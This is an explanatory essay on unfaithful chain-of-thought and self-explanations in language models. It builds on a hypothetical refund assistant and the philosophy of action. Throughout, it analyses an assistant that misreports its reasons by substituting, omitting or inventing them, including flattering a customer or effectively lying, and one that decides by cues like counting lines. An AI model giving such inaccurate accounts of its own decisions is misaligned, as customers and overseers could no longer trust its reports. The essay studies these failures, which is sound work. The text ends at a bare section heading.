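# Deviantly formed decisions and misreported reasons in language models

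## Reasons, decisions and explanations in people and in language models

Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write out reasons for their answers and actions. Some write their reasoning before the answer, and nearly any of them will explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. Researchers usually ask whether such text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. The text can mislead in two largely unrelated ways. In deviant formation, the model's reasons cause its decision, but not by working as reasons. In a misreport, the decision is properly based on the model's reasons, but the explanation misstates them. Both resemble problems in the philosophy of human action, and much of the vocabulary comes from that field.

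Suppose a shop uses a language model assistant for customer service. The shop requires the assistant to grant a refund if the item arrived damaged and the customer reported it within 30 days, and gives it no authority to grant one otherwise. A customer writes that her lamp arrived with a cracked base. The order record shows that the lamp was delivered 12 days ago and that she has bought from the shop for nine years. Her message is also rather long. The assistant grants the refund and tells her she is getting it because the lamp arrived damaged and she reported it within 30 days.

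The outcome is correct, but a manager who reads the log can't tell from the refund alone whether the crack and the date led to the decision, whether they did so in the way a rule about damage and dates requires, or whether the assistant's explanation of the decision is true. The log would look the same if the assistant had granted the refund only because the customer had bought from the shop for nine years. Whether the decision was made properly and whether the explanation is true are also separate questions. The assistant could apply the rule correctly and then tell the customer that it had made an exception for a loyal buyer. Or the crack could make the complaint long, and the length could trigger the refund, in which case an accurate explanation would describe a decision procedure that no shop wants.

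### Having a reason and acting for it

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), gave the question of how a decision comes about its modern form. Donald Davidson asked there what relation holds between a reason and an action when the reason explains the action. He began with the "primary reason", which has two parts. One is a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, which can be a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge or almost anything else that counts in an action's favour. The other is a belief that the action is of that kind. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. Her desire and belief together show what counted in favour of flipping it from her point of view.

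A person can have a desire and a belief that make sense of an action, and take that action, without the pair being why she did it. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate this in *Action*, their entry for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believes he can get both at Gus's. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the trip. If he in fact went for the haircut, then the wish for cream soda was a reason he had but not the reason for which he went, and we can't tell this from how well each reason fits the trip.

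Many of Davidson's contemporaries, under Wittgenstein's influence, thought that reasons explain actions without causing them. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm as he approaches a turn. On this view, we understand the movement once we see that he is near a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and knows that raising an arm is how one signals. Davidson accepted that these facts make the movement intelligible, but objected that they could all be true without settling why the driver raised his arm. Perhaps the driver saw a friend on the pavement. "He raised his arm because he had a reason to signal" means more than "he raised his arm and he had a reason to signal", and Davidson proposed that the difference is that the reason caused the action. He argued largely that nobody had offered another adequate account of the difference.

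Melden argued that the link between a reason and an action could not be causal, because causes and effects must be logically separate and wanting to signal is bound up with the very idea of signalling. Davidson replied that this logical connection comes from how we describe the events. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum illustrate the reply with sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are two things, one of which causes the other. Once this objection had been answered, the causal theory of action became the most widely held view in the field. On this theory, something counts as an intentional action because of its causal connection to the agent's mental states.

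The causal theory of action still has rivals, which must meet what philosophers now call Davidson's Challenge by saying what separates the reasons that explain an action from those that merely could have. Löhrer and Sehon, whom Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum discuss, answer it with counterfactuals. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it if it weren't delicious, but not if it weren't healthy, then health was her reason. Löhrer and Sehon ground these counterfactuals in the purposive structure of the action, not in causal relations between mental states and movements. Both sides accept Davidson's distinction, and both can use the question of what would have happened if one of the reasons had been missing. With a language model, unlike with Mary, an experimenter can often test this directly.

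Davidson also noted that a fitting reason can cause an act without the person acting for that reason because, as his later work brought out, the reason can cause the act by the wrong route. He recognised, too, that people can be mistaken about their own reasons. Somebody who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive led to the poisoning. Davidson thought people usually know their reasons without consulting evidence, but psychologists have found more confabulation, the sincere invention of reasons, than his view suggests. There is no comparable presumption that a language model knows its own reasons.

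### Decisions, chains of thought and faithfulness

A system makes a decision when it settles what it will answer or do. In this sense, both Larry and a refund assistant can make decisions. Calling the refund the assistant's decision means that something in its processing settled the matter that way, and implies nothing about consciousness. A reason for which the assistant decided is a consideration it actually decided on, not just one that favours the refund. The basis of the decision is all such considerations together, each having its effect because of its content. The crack and the 12 days favour the refund whatever happened inside the assistant, but whether they were the basis of its decision depends on what happened there.

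Two kinds of text may bear on that fact. The first is a chain of thought, which a model writes before its answer. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and feeds the growing text back into itself, so it can use early lines to produce later ones. Models that write a chain of thought can solve problems with many dependent steps that they could not solve in a single pass through the network. But Millière and Buckner also report evidence that the content and logical validity of these chains can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on chains that make no sense. So if the assistant first writes that the lamp is damaged, that 12 is less than 30 and that a refund is due, those lines may carry out the reasoning,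 report reasoning that happens elsewhere in the network, or do some of each.

A later explanation is what the model produces about a decision after making it, like the sentence to the customer. It can describe the decision accurately or inaccurately, but it can't have helped cause the refund.

The standard term for assessing either kind of text is faithfulness, and the usual reference for its definition is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which traces the term "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg mainly wanted to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is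 right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this tool because the nicer-looking highlights would signal correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached them. The assistant's sentence about damage and 30 days is plausible in this sense, because it is what a good clerk would have written.

That separation was worth making, but the definition leaves "reasoning process" undefined. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how two of them could be compared, and find no standard answer. Instead, they identify the assumptions researchers had been relying on. One, the Model Assumption, holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. But two refund assistants could agree on every possible request even though one checks for damage and compares dates while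 the other looks each request up in a vast stored table. Under the Model Assumption, they reason the same way. An explainer that correctly told them apart would count as *unfaithful*, because it would give different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg don't defend the assumption and leave its merits for later discussion, but a notion of faithfulness built on it cannot take account of how a decision came about.

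Tests by erasure have a subtler version of the same problem. The experimenter deletes whatever the explanation cites as important and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the experimenter deletes the customer's description of the crack and the assistant now refuses. The refusal would fit the explanation's sentence about damage, but it would also occur if the description had mattered only because it made the message long. The test shows that the passage made a difference, but it doesn't show whether the passage's content did.

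Low faithfulness can therefore come from two sources. The assistant may reason well but misreport its reasoning, as when it applies the rule and then credits the refund to the customer's loyalty. Or the considerations named in the explanation may have caused the refund without the assistant reasoning from them, as in the case of the long message. In the loyalty case, the shop should distrust the explanations but may keep relying on the decisions. In the long-message case, it should distrust the decisions, and more accurate explanations would not stop the assistant from refunding the wrong people. High faithfulness does not show that a decision was well reasoned either, because an assistant could faithfully report that the length of the message triggered the refund.

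### The objection that models have no reasons

All this supposes that a model has reasons, which many people deny. One blunt form of the denial is Sarkar's (2024) claim that models' accounts of their own output are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the mechanical process behind the prediction. Taken strictly, this would also rule out human explanations, since a clerk who cites the crack and the date isn't describing neurons. Davidson argues that a causal claim can be true without using the terms of the underlying laws. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, although no law of nature is about newspapers. He allowed that the laws behind our reasons might be neurological, chemical or physical. A sentence about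 damage could likewise be true of a process that consists of matrix multiplications, though this possibility doesn't establish that it is.

Graff (2025) makes a more careful objection in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, published in *Minds and Machines*. Explainable AI is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models whose inner workings people cannot read directly. Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, had argued that such techniques reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff replies that neither main account of reason explanations fits. On causal or dispositional accounts, being moved by a reason involves normative attitudes, such as regarding something as counting in an action's favour, and it is unclear how the internal states of such a model could ground them. On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows why the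 decision seemed good from the decider's own perspective. This requires a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can accurately answer further questions about why the decider thought the action worth doing. Graff finds that these models and the methods that explain them meet neither requirement. He prefers to speak of causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons may raise false expectations and lead users to rely on the systems too much.

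Unlike Graff's target, a heat map over an image, the refund assistant will produce an answer when someone asks why a particular factor mattered. This doesn't resolve the difficulty, because Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and their accuracy is in doubt.

*How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if large language models think at all, they probably only associate, passing from one representation to another as a person passes from Paris to France, without inferring anything. Gottlieb and colleagues identify an association by the fact that argument cannot change it. Someone who was once sick after eating lutefisk will feel queasy at the smell, even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. Associations can instead be changed by extinction (presenting one thing repeatedly without the other) and counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to it).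 Gottlieb and colleagues argue that further training on text works like extinction and that training on human ratings works like counterconditioning. They set aside adjustments to settings such as the randomness of the output because these don't act on any particular transition.

It is hard to say whether a model can respond to reasons given in conversation. A model told that Baltimore is not in Texas may stop naming it as the Texan capital, which looks a lot like responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that it is. A fact may favour a conclusion without motivating anybody, and they argue that, on the main accounts of motivating reasons, a consideration can motivate only an agent who believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly stored in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so nothing a user types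 can become one of the model's beliefs or, therefore, one of its reasons. On this argument, the crack in the lamp could not be a reason for which the assistant granted anything, because the assistant was told of it only in the customer's message.

The step from belief to storage seems the weakest. Suppose a clerk with severe amnesia, who can no longer form lasting memories, reads the complaint, checks the date on the form and approves the refund. It would be strange to deny that he approved it because of the damage just because he will soon forget the lamp. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. Models also have passing states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish a model's weights from its activations, the temporary patterns that arise as it processes a text, and argue that activations represent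 the world and causally affect what the model writes. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, so their argument does not establish that the crack was the assistant's reason in the full sense, only that fixed weights alone cannot rule it out. It remains disputed whether a passing representation that guides the output is enough like a belief.

A functional reply doesn't require settling the dispute about belief. We can ask whether the model represents a consideration and whether that representation affects the output *through its content*. Millière and Buckner set two conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must reliably carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. In their example, researchers test whether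 a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect singular or plural from the model's activations. They then remove that information and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. If the model starts producing verbs that don't agree with their subjects, it had been using the information.

Othello-GPT provides a sharper demonstration. Li and colleagues trained this small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read the state of each of the 64 squares from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Millière and Buckner recount later experiments in which researchers altered the model's internal record of a square, and its next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. Merely damaging the network would not predictably have had this effect.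 However, further study found that the model seems to rely on a loose collection of local rules rather than one consistent procedure for tracking the board, so the content of its internal record can affect its move in some positions and not in others.

In the corresponding experiment on the refund assistant, researchers would find the state that represents the time since delivery and change it. Changing it from 12 days to 25 should leave the refund in place, and changing it to 40 should produce a refusal. Changing the represented condition of the lamp from cracked to intact should also produce a refusal, while adding chatter about the weather to the message should have no effect. If so, the representations of the crack and the date affected the output because of their content, and in a clear sense the crack and the date formed the basis of the decision.

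Gottlieb and colleagues could answer that a rich enough set of associations would pass, since training might simply have tied "cracked" and small numbers to refunds. A further test is to change the shop's instructions to allow only 10 days and see whether the same 12-day complaint gets a refusal. A procedure that works the same way whatever number appears in the rule is closer to what Millière and Buckner, following Nicholas Shea, call a non-content-specific computation, which is often taken as the mark of reasoning proper. Such a procedure still responds to what its inputs represent, but it isn't tied to particular ones. Other research they review suggests that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn such procedures, though in language models stored knowledge of the world sometimes overrides them. The functional question therefore has more and less demanding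 versions, and anyone answering it should say which version they mean.

This weaker, functional reading leaves out the agent's point of view, from which Davidson's reasons show an action in a favourable light. Experiments of the sort just described don't show that the assistant wanted to follow the shop's rule, or that the customer's lamp mattered to it. The reading also leaves out Paul Boghossian's taking condition, the requirement that a person who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion. Millière and Buckner point out that even the claim that a state *represents* the date, and could therefore be wrong about it, needs more than successful interventions. It also needs an account of what the state is for, usually drawn from the training that shaped it.

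Much of what people normally do with reasons does not apply to a shop's AI assistant. If the assistant refuses a refund on bad grounds, calling the decision badly reasoned is more like calling a set of scales inaccurate than blaming a clerk, and the shop is responsible for the decision. A false explanation from the assistant is not necessarily a lie. When a clerk tells a customer that she qualifies because she reported the damage in time, the clerk also more or less commits to treating the next such customer the same way. The assistant makes no such commitment when it gives that explanation, and whether the next customer with a cracked lamp gets a refund depends on a mechanism that the explanation may or may not describe. Graff's warning about over-reliance applies most strongly here, since a customer who reads the word "because" will ordinarily take the explanation as she would a clerk's.

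## Decisions caused by reasons in the wrong way

The cracked lamp that leads to a refund only by making the complaint longer has a well-known human counterpart. In a 1973 paper that Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum quote, Davidson described a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. He never chose to loosen it, and he did not do it intentionally.

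The climber's desire and belief together form a primary reason in Davidson's sense, and they caused his hold to loosen. A theory on which reasons explain an action whenever they fit it and cause it would therefore wrongly imply that he dropped the man on purpose. Brewer argues that the theory goes wrong because, although the climber would not have let go without those reasons, the fact that they were reasons for letting go was "causally irrelevant".

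Deviant formation is the same fault in the making of a decision. It occurs when the decider has reasons that favour the decision and those reasons cause it, but not as reasons. Here, a reason favours a decision if it counts towards it given what the decider wants or the rule the decider is supposed to apply. The wish to be rid of the weight therefore favours letting go, even though it is a dreadful reason for dropping someone. A reason causes a decision *as a reason* if it causes it because it favours it.

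### From a slipping hand to a decision

Davidson's climber doesn't quite fit this definition, because he makes no decision. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that loosening one's grip out of nervousness is not intentional under any description, and so is not an action.

Suppose instead that the thought of being rid of his partner makes the climber panic, and in his panic he decides to do the first thing he thinks of, which is to open his hand. This time he carries out his decision and opens his hand intentionally. But getting rid of the weight was not his reason for deciding to open it. If the frightening thought had been that his partner's fall would drag him off the mountain too, he would have panicked just as badly and still opened his hand.

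If the panic only made him quicker to act on a wish he already had, and he opened his hand in order to be rid of the weight, then the wish was his reason for opening it. His decision is deviantly formed only if the panic would have led him to decide to open his hand regardless of what the frightening thought gave him reason to do.

*Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry, 2009) quotes a more everyday case from David Velleman. A man meets an old friend to resolve a minor difference. The friend's offhand comments provoke him into sharper and sharper replies, and they part in anger. Later he realises that in the weeks before the meeting his accumulated grievances had crystallised into a resolve to end the friendship, and that this resolve had made his remarks hurtful. His own desires caused the decision, and the decision caused the behaviour, yet he can believe that the decision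 was "induced in me but not formed by me".

Barry finds it hard to say exactly what happens in this story. The man seems to have had the goal of ending the friendship, and that goal affected what he did. But if resentment produced his words without his direction, he may have lost the control that intentional action requires.

The case is less clearly deviant than the panicking climber's. The man's grievances were about his friend, and they led him to resolve to end the friendship. If his friend's remarks over the years had been kind, he would not have formed that resolve. So the content of his reasons affected what he decided, in the direction one would expect. Velleman's objection is that the man himself did not take part in the decision. Requiring him to take part is stricter than the definition of deviant formation, and the requirement would be hard to apply to a language model, because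 it is unclear what the model's taking part would add to the processing that settles the answer. On the functional reading of reasons, the man's decision is based on his grievances, even if he played little part in making it.

Beliefs can go wrong in a similar way. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, discuss a case from Alvin Plantinga in which he suddenly sees Silvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This rattles him, and he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. The belief about Silvia helped to cause the belief about his leg but is not his evidence for it.

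Seeing Silvia doesn't suggest that anybody's leg hurts, so the case lacks a reason that favours the conclusion. We can add one by supposing that a trustworthy friend shouts, "Your leg is about to hurt!", and the shout makes Plantinga spill the tea. The warning is decent evidence for his belief that his leg hurts, and it causes that belief. But he holds the belief because he can feel the pain, and he would have formed it even if the friend had shouted, "Your leg is perfectly safe!"

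### The link between reasons and decision

Philosophers of action sort deviant cases by where the causal chain goes wrong. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his victim and misses, and the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. This chain goes wrong after the man has acted, whereas the climber's goes wrong before he can act. Keil lists four pairs of names for roughly this contrast, though he notes that they are not completely equivalent: internal and external (Davidson), basic and non-basic (John Bishop), primary and secondary (Alfred Mele), and antecedential and consequential (Myles Brand).

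The term "antecedential" is especially unclear. Barry defines antecedential deviance as a faulty link between mental events and bodily movements. In his example, Robyn intends to wave her hand to get her cat off the windowsill. Thinking about how violently the cat may react makes her hand shake, and the cat jumps down when it sees the shaking. But Barry also applies the term to Marti, whose hypnotist boyfriend makes her want to impress him and believe that buying hockey tickets would do it. She forms an intention to buy them and puts her money on the counter. Marti's intention leads to her movement in the normal way, so any fault lies in how the intention came about.

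"Tertiary" deviance also has more than one meaning. Keil uses the term, which is Mele's, for cases in which someone succeeds through a mistaken assumption, such as taking one person for another. Shepherd's *The Shape of Agency* (2021) uses it for faults in the history of the mental state behind an action.

Deviant formation concerns only the link from reasons to decision, so the slipping hand, the wild pigs and Marti are not cases of it. The hypnotist gave Marti her desire and belief, but she forms her intention from them in the ordinary way, because they support it. Barry thinks the manipulation prevents her from acting intentionally, but even if he is right, her decision rests on her reasons. The refund assistant also got its rule from somebody else, and that alone doesn't make its refunds deviant.

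### What "the right way" requires

Davidson said that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and philosophers have since tried to say what that means. Many appeal to sensitivity. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain that the climber's hands would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had realised that a safety latch fastened it to his hips. Bishop required behaviour to be sensitive to the content of the intention, so that if the agent had intended something different, the behaviour would have differed correspondingly. Applied to the earlier step from reasons to decision, the requirement is that if the reasons had been different, the decision would have differed correspondingly.

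"Correspondingly" means that the decision must change in line with what the thought recommends. The content of the climber's thought did matter in a loose sense, since a thought about lunch would not have unnerved him. But it affected how frightened he was, not which option the fright favoured. The test is therefore to keep the thought equally frightening and reverse what it recommends. The climber would still open his hand, so his decision is deviant. Velleman's man would not end the friendship if his friend had been kind to him, so his decision passes.

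In a stricter version, from a passage that Hussain quotes, someone acts for a reason only if its "justifying force" influences or guides him. The functional reading requires only that a system respond to the right facts in the right pattern, which it could do without registering that those facts justify anything.

Keil objects that a causal theory like Davidson's cannot use this kind of test. Such a theory treats causation as a relation between events, however they are described, and can appeal only to the attitudes that caused the movement. An agent who is deliberating also lacks the knowledge needed to work out what would have happened with a different intention. This is a fair complaint against including the test in a definition of intentional action, but it matters much less to an experimenter studying how a language model reached a decision, because they can run the same case again with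 different content.

Other philosophers start from control. Murray and Henne, in *Introduction to Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Action*, report that many eventually agreed on a diagnosis of this sort, namely that the climber's movements don't unfold according to a plan. Shepherd works the idea out in more detail. On his account, an agent has control if it can repeatedly and flexibly bring its behaviour into line with a plan across a suitable range of circumstances. A particular piece of behaviour is then non-deviant if it meets three requirements:

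- The plan is among its causes.
- It matches the plan about as well as the agent normally manages in circumstances of that type.
- It came about through causal pathways that lead to that degree of success often enough in those circumstances.

Shepherd illustrates the failure with his last high school basketball game. An opponent, surprised and nervous, jumped with his back to the basket and flipped up a hopeless shot, which spun in. He could not have done that regularly, and players don't normally score that way. The panicking climber's case is similar, because someone who panics and takes the nearest option will only occasionally make the decision that his aims call for. Shepherd intends his account to cover mental actions, which could include making a decision, but he sets aside faults in how a mental state came about. To apply his account to the link between reasons and decision, we have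 to treat deciding as something the agent does according to a plan, such as a plan to follow the shop's rule.

Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for reasons to cause an action. He thought a complete account would amount to a strict law, on which specified conditions always produce an intentional action of a certain type, and he held that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical. Keil agrees, and argues that deviant chains do not, strictly speaking, deviate from the agent's plan, because plans leave most things open, much as *Madame Bovary* leaves open whether Emma has a mole on her right shoulder. The gunman never thought about pigs, so nothing in his plan ruled them out, and he can say "I didn't mean to do it like that" only afterwards.

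To keep the agent from saying whatever he likes afterwards, Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known what would happen. A footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper on its way into the net presumably would have, so he scored intentionally. The climber presumably would not have agreed in advance to let panic determine what he did. On this view, we can recognise deviant cases one at a time, but we shouldn't expect a formula that identifies them all.

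### A refund approved by counting lines

Suppose the refund assistant writes a chain of thought in which it lists, one to a line, whatever it finds in the customer's message and the order record:

- The base of the lamp is cracked.
- The lamp arrived 12 days ago.
- The customer has bought from the shop for nine years.
- She still has the packaging.
- She attached a photograph.
- She would rather have her money back than a replacement.

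Suppose also that training has made the network tend to approve a refund after a list of five or more lines and refuse one after a shorter list. The assistant approves the refund.

Under the shop's rule, the crack and the date favour the refund. They also help to cause it, because without those two lines the list would have had only four and the assistant would have refused. But they affect the decision only by adding to the number of lines, regardless of their content. A line recording that the base was intact would have counted just as much as the line about the crack, and a customer whose undamaged lamp arrived 90 days ago would also have got a refund if she had given the assistant enough to write down.

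The position of a line could have the same effect. The assistant might approve whenever the delivery date comes last in the list, whatever the date is. In either version the chain of thought would look excellent, since every line is true and it includes the two lines that matter under the rule. Only an experiment that changes what the lines say could show whether a real model decides this way.

Counting facts is not always deviant. If the assistant sorted the facts into those for and against a refund and then went with the longer list, its method would be crude, but the content of each line would still matter. An intact base, for example, would count against the refund. In the deviant version, every line makes approval more likely, whichever side it supports. Deviance can also affect one reason and not another. If the assistant checks that the lamp is damaged but treats the date as just another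 line, its decision is based partly on the crack but not on the date.

On Shepherd's account, it is less certain whether the line-counting assistant's decision is deviant. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 long lists come from customers who qualify. If the relevant circumstances are the requests this shop usually gets, counting lines nearly always leads to the right decision, and the refund may count as non-deviant. If they include talkative customers with undamaged lamps, it won't. Shepherd thinks the range of circumstances should be based on the actual case and include every causally relevant feature of it. This favours the wider range, because the number of lines and their content can vary separately, but he admits that such judgements are often difficult. The definition of deviant formation avoids this problem because it depends on how the reasons had their effect, not on how often the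 result is right. An assistant that gives refunds because of the number of lines rather than because of a crack therefore still meets the definition, even if it is right 95 times out of 100.

Keil holds that we can identify a deviant chain only afterwards, when the agent looks back and sees what he did not mean. In the example, the shop wrote down in advance which facts should lead to a refund, so nobody has to wait for hindsight or ask the assistant what it meant. We can put Lumer's question to the shop, which would hardly have used the assistant if it had known that it was counting lines. Keil's view still fits the example to some extent, because writing the rule down doesn't make the deviance visible. He imagines a gunman whose shot hits its target, and who learns only many years later that the bullet had bounced off a rock. The shot was a ricochet all along, and a shop could likewise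 go for years without noticing how its assistant was deciding refunds.

### Bad reasons and idle reasons

A decision can be bad without being deviantly formed. Suppose the assistant has misread its instructions and thinks that anyone who has been a customer for more than five years qualifies for a refund. It grants this customer a refund because she has bought from the shop for nine years. Her loyalty is irrelevant under the real rule, but the assistant is still using it as a reason. If the record showed two years instead of nine, the assistant would refuse.

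Velleman, in a reply to critics, distinguishes reasons that justify an action from reasons that explain it. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. Velleman adds that other considerations can also trigger the psychological process by which justifying reasons influence a rational agent. The assistant that rewards loyalty has such a process running on the wrong input. The shop can fix this by correcting the instructions, whereas doing the same for the line-counting assistant would have no effect unless it happened to change the length of the assistant's lists.

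In other cases, the reasons the assistant lists don't cause its decision. It might list the crack and the date but approve the refund because it approves every request for less than £20, or because somebody has planted a hint in the message. The crack and the date are like Larry's wish for cream soda, which wasn't why he went to the barber. This assistant still grants the refund if we delete the list. The line-counting assistant, by contrast, refuses if we delete its list, but still approves if we keep the list and reverse the meaning of every line.

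Some philosophers doubt that a belief can be based only on reasons that cause it. Bondy and Carter discuss a superstitious lawyer who believes that his client is innocent because of a tarot reading. The reading also prompts him to re-examine the evidence, and he sees that it proves her innocence. If he stopped trusting the cards, public opinion would keep him from seeing this. Only his trust in the cards produces and sustains his belief, yet it is natural to think that the evidence now justifies him in holding it. One type of theory would explain this by holding that a belief is based on a reason whenever the believer thinks it is a good reason for that belief.

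Under that theory, the crack would be the basis of the assistant's refund decision whenever the assistant considered it a good reason, even if something else had produced the approval. John Turri objects that a person can consider a reason good without basing a belief on it. That seems right, and it matters especially for language models, which can produce a good reason for almost any answer. Turri and Robert Audi instead accept that the lawyer's belief is not justified. Their verdict is a little uncomfortable, but it preserves the distinction between having a good reason and basing a decision on it.

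### Deviance and malfunction

An engineer might find this analysis too elaborate, since an assistant that grants refunds by counting lines is simply broken. David Armstrong took a similar view of the climber, comparing the mind to a computer whose internal processes have become so disorganised that its output no longer results from standard computing. Alvin Goldman thought it unfair to expect philosophers to describe how wants and beliefs normally lead to action, because the details belong to neurophysiology.

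Keil replies that the climber's practical reasoning may be sound, and that the processes behind a nervous grip may be physiologically normal. Neurophysiologists could not look for the fault until someone had told them which cases were deviant, and identifying those cases requires talking about reasons and intentions. They might then find that the deviant cases have nothing physical in common. Mele is more hopeful and suggests that the climber's motor control system shows a detectable anomaly. Keil leaves this open for cases like the climber's, but argues that looking for an anomaly could not work in the wild pigs case, where everything inside the gunman works as it should.

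Keil's reply is even stronger for a trained network. The line-counting assistant does all its arithmetic correctly, using the weights that training produced. If its training happened to reward approvals after long lists, it learned to count lines, and by that standard it hasn't malfunctioned. It has certainly malfunctioned by the shop's standard, but to explain how, the engineer would have to say that the lines affect the decision through their number rather than their content, which is a description of deviant formation.

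Turri's account of non-deviant causation runs into the same difficulty. He holds that a belief is based on a reason if the reason's causing the belief manifests one of the believer's cognitive traits. Similarly, a microwave manifests its power to heat things when it boils a cup of water normally, but not when it malfunctions and starts a fire that boils the water. Unlike the malfunctioning microwave, the line-counting assistant does manifest a stable trait when it gives refunds, but it is the wrong trait. Turri's condition would therefore have to specify a disposition to respond to the content of reasons.

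An assistant can also malfunction without any deviance. Suppose a fault makes it read "12 days" as "42 days", so it refuses the refund as too late. It still bases its decision on the number it read, and it would have approved the refund if it had read the number correctly. The shop needs to fix how the assistant reads the number of days, but not how it decides.

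## Explanations that misstate a sound basis

The refund assistant can also make a sound decision but misreport its reason. Suppose it grants the refund because the lamp is cracked and 12 days is within the limit, and would have done the same if the customer had been with the shop for only one year. It then tells her that the shop is making an exception because she has been such a loyal customer. She has been loyal, and some shops do make exceptions for loyal customers, but her loyalty did not affect the decision.

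The message misreports the reason for the refund, but nothing is wrong with the refund itself. The same people would get refunds for the same reasons if the assistant rewrote the message or sent none.

### Omitting, substituting and inventing reasons

The loyalty message is a substitution, because it replaces the facts that led to the refund with another fact about the case. The assistant could also have misled the customer by omission, telling her only that the lamp arrived damaged. Every explanation leaves something out, so an incomplete one is a misreport only when the reader will naturally assume that the reasons given are the whole basis. If the customer concludes that the shop refunds damaged lamps no matter when people complain, and waits 45 days next time, leaving out the date has misled her about how the assistant decided.

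An invented reason was never part of the case. The assistant might write that the courier had confirmed the damage when nobody had contacted the courier. The assistant also invents reasons when it gives them for a decision it made without any.

These labels describe how an explanation is wrong, not why. A speaker may not know the basis and make up a plausible one, or may know something about it but get it wrong. A liar knows the basis and gives a different one to mislead. A clerk who had just checked the date and then gave the customer's loyalty as the reason would probably be lying, or at least flattering her.

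It is harder to say which of these applies to the assistant. If the processing that composed the message had no information about the date check, the message came from something like ignorance. It would be a lie, even in a functional sense, only if the assistant represented the date check as its basis and wrote about loyalty in order to give the customer a false belief. A shop's instruction to make customers feel valued could produce the same sentence even if neither condition were met. The wording alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, which is one reason researchers test models' self-reports in other ways.

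### The stocking experiment

Psychologists documented this problem in people long before language models could explain themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study they ran in a store, presented as a consumer survey. They showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked which was the best quality, and then asked why. The shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. None of them mentioned the position of the stockings, and when asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it, often with a worried look.

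The experimenters had found the effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers might habitually hold off on the things they see first.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked for a reason, people instead judge which causes would be plausible. They cite a stocking's knit rather than its place on a table because only the knit is a plausible reason for liking it.

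Another of their experiments supports this conclusion better than the stocking experiment does. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the reported emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description thought that it had increased the impact. When the other students were shown the description, they predicted nearly the same effect. The readers' reports matched other people's guesses, which suggests that the readers were guessing too.

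On this theory, people will often be right about why they made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports whenever the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible. A clerk who refunds a lamp because it is cracked will say so, even if he has no special insight into his own mind. A true explanation is therefore weak evidence that the speaker has access to the basis of the decision.

Nisbett and Wilson also listed weaknesses in their studies. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. An influence can also be necessary for a response without being its only cause. In one study, learning the word pair "ocean-moon" made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, but they gave reasons such as that their mothers used it. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose only from 10 to 20 per cent, so their mothers'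 use of Tide may well have been part of the reason.

The position of the stockings was an outside influence on the shoppers' choices, not a reason for them, so the study isn't a simple case of people misstating a sound basis. We need to know what the choices were based on to say what the shoppers got wrong.

### Reasons and the facts behind them

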